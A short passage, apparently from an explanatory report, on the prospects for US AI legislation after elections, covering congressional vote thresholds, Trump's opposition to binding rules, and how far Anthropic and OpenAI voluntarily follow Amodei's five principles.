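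The elections improved the chances of passing a law, but passage is still not likely. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks an AI bill could attract the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Narrower measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, might win that many votes.

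In early December, no American law required any of Amodei's five principles in full. Anthropic was following its own versions of several, and OpenAI had given some evaluators access and proposed a way to measure progress. Both companies could change these arrangements at any time.
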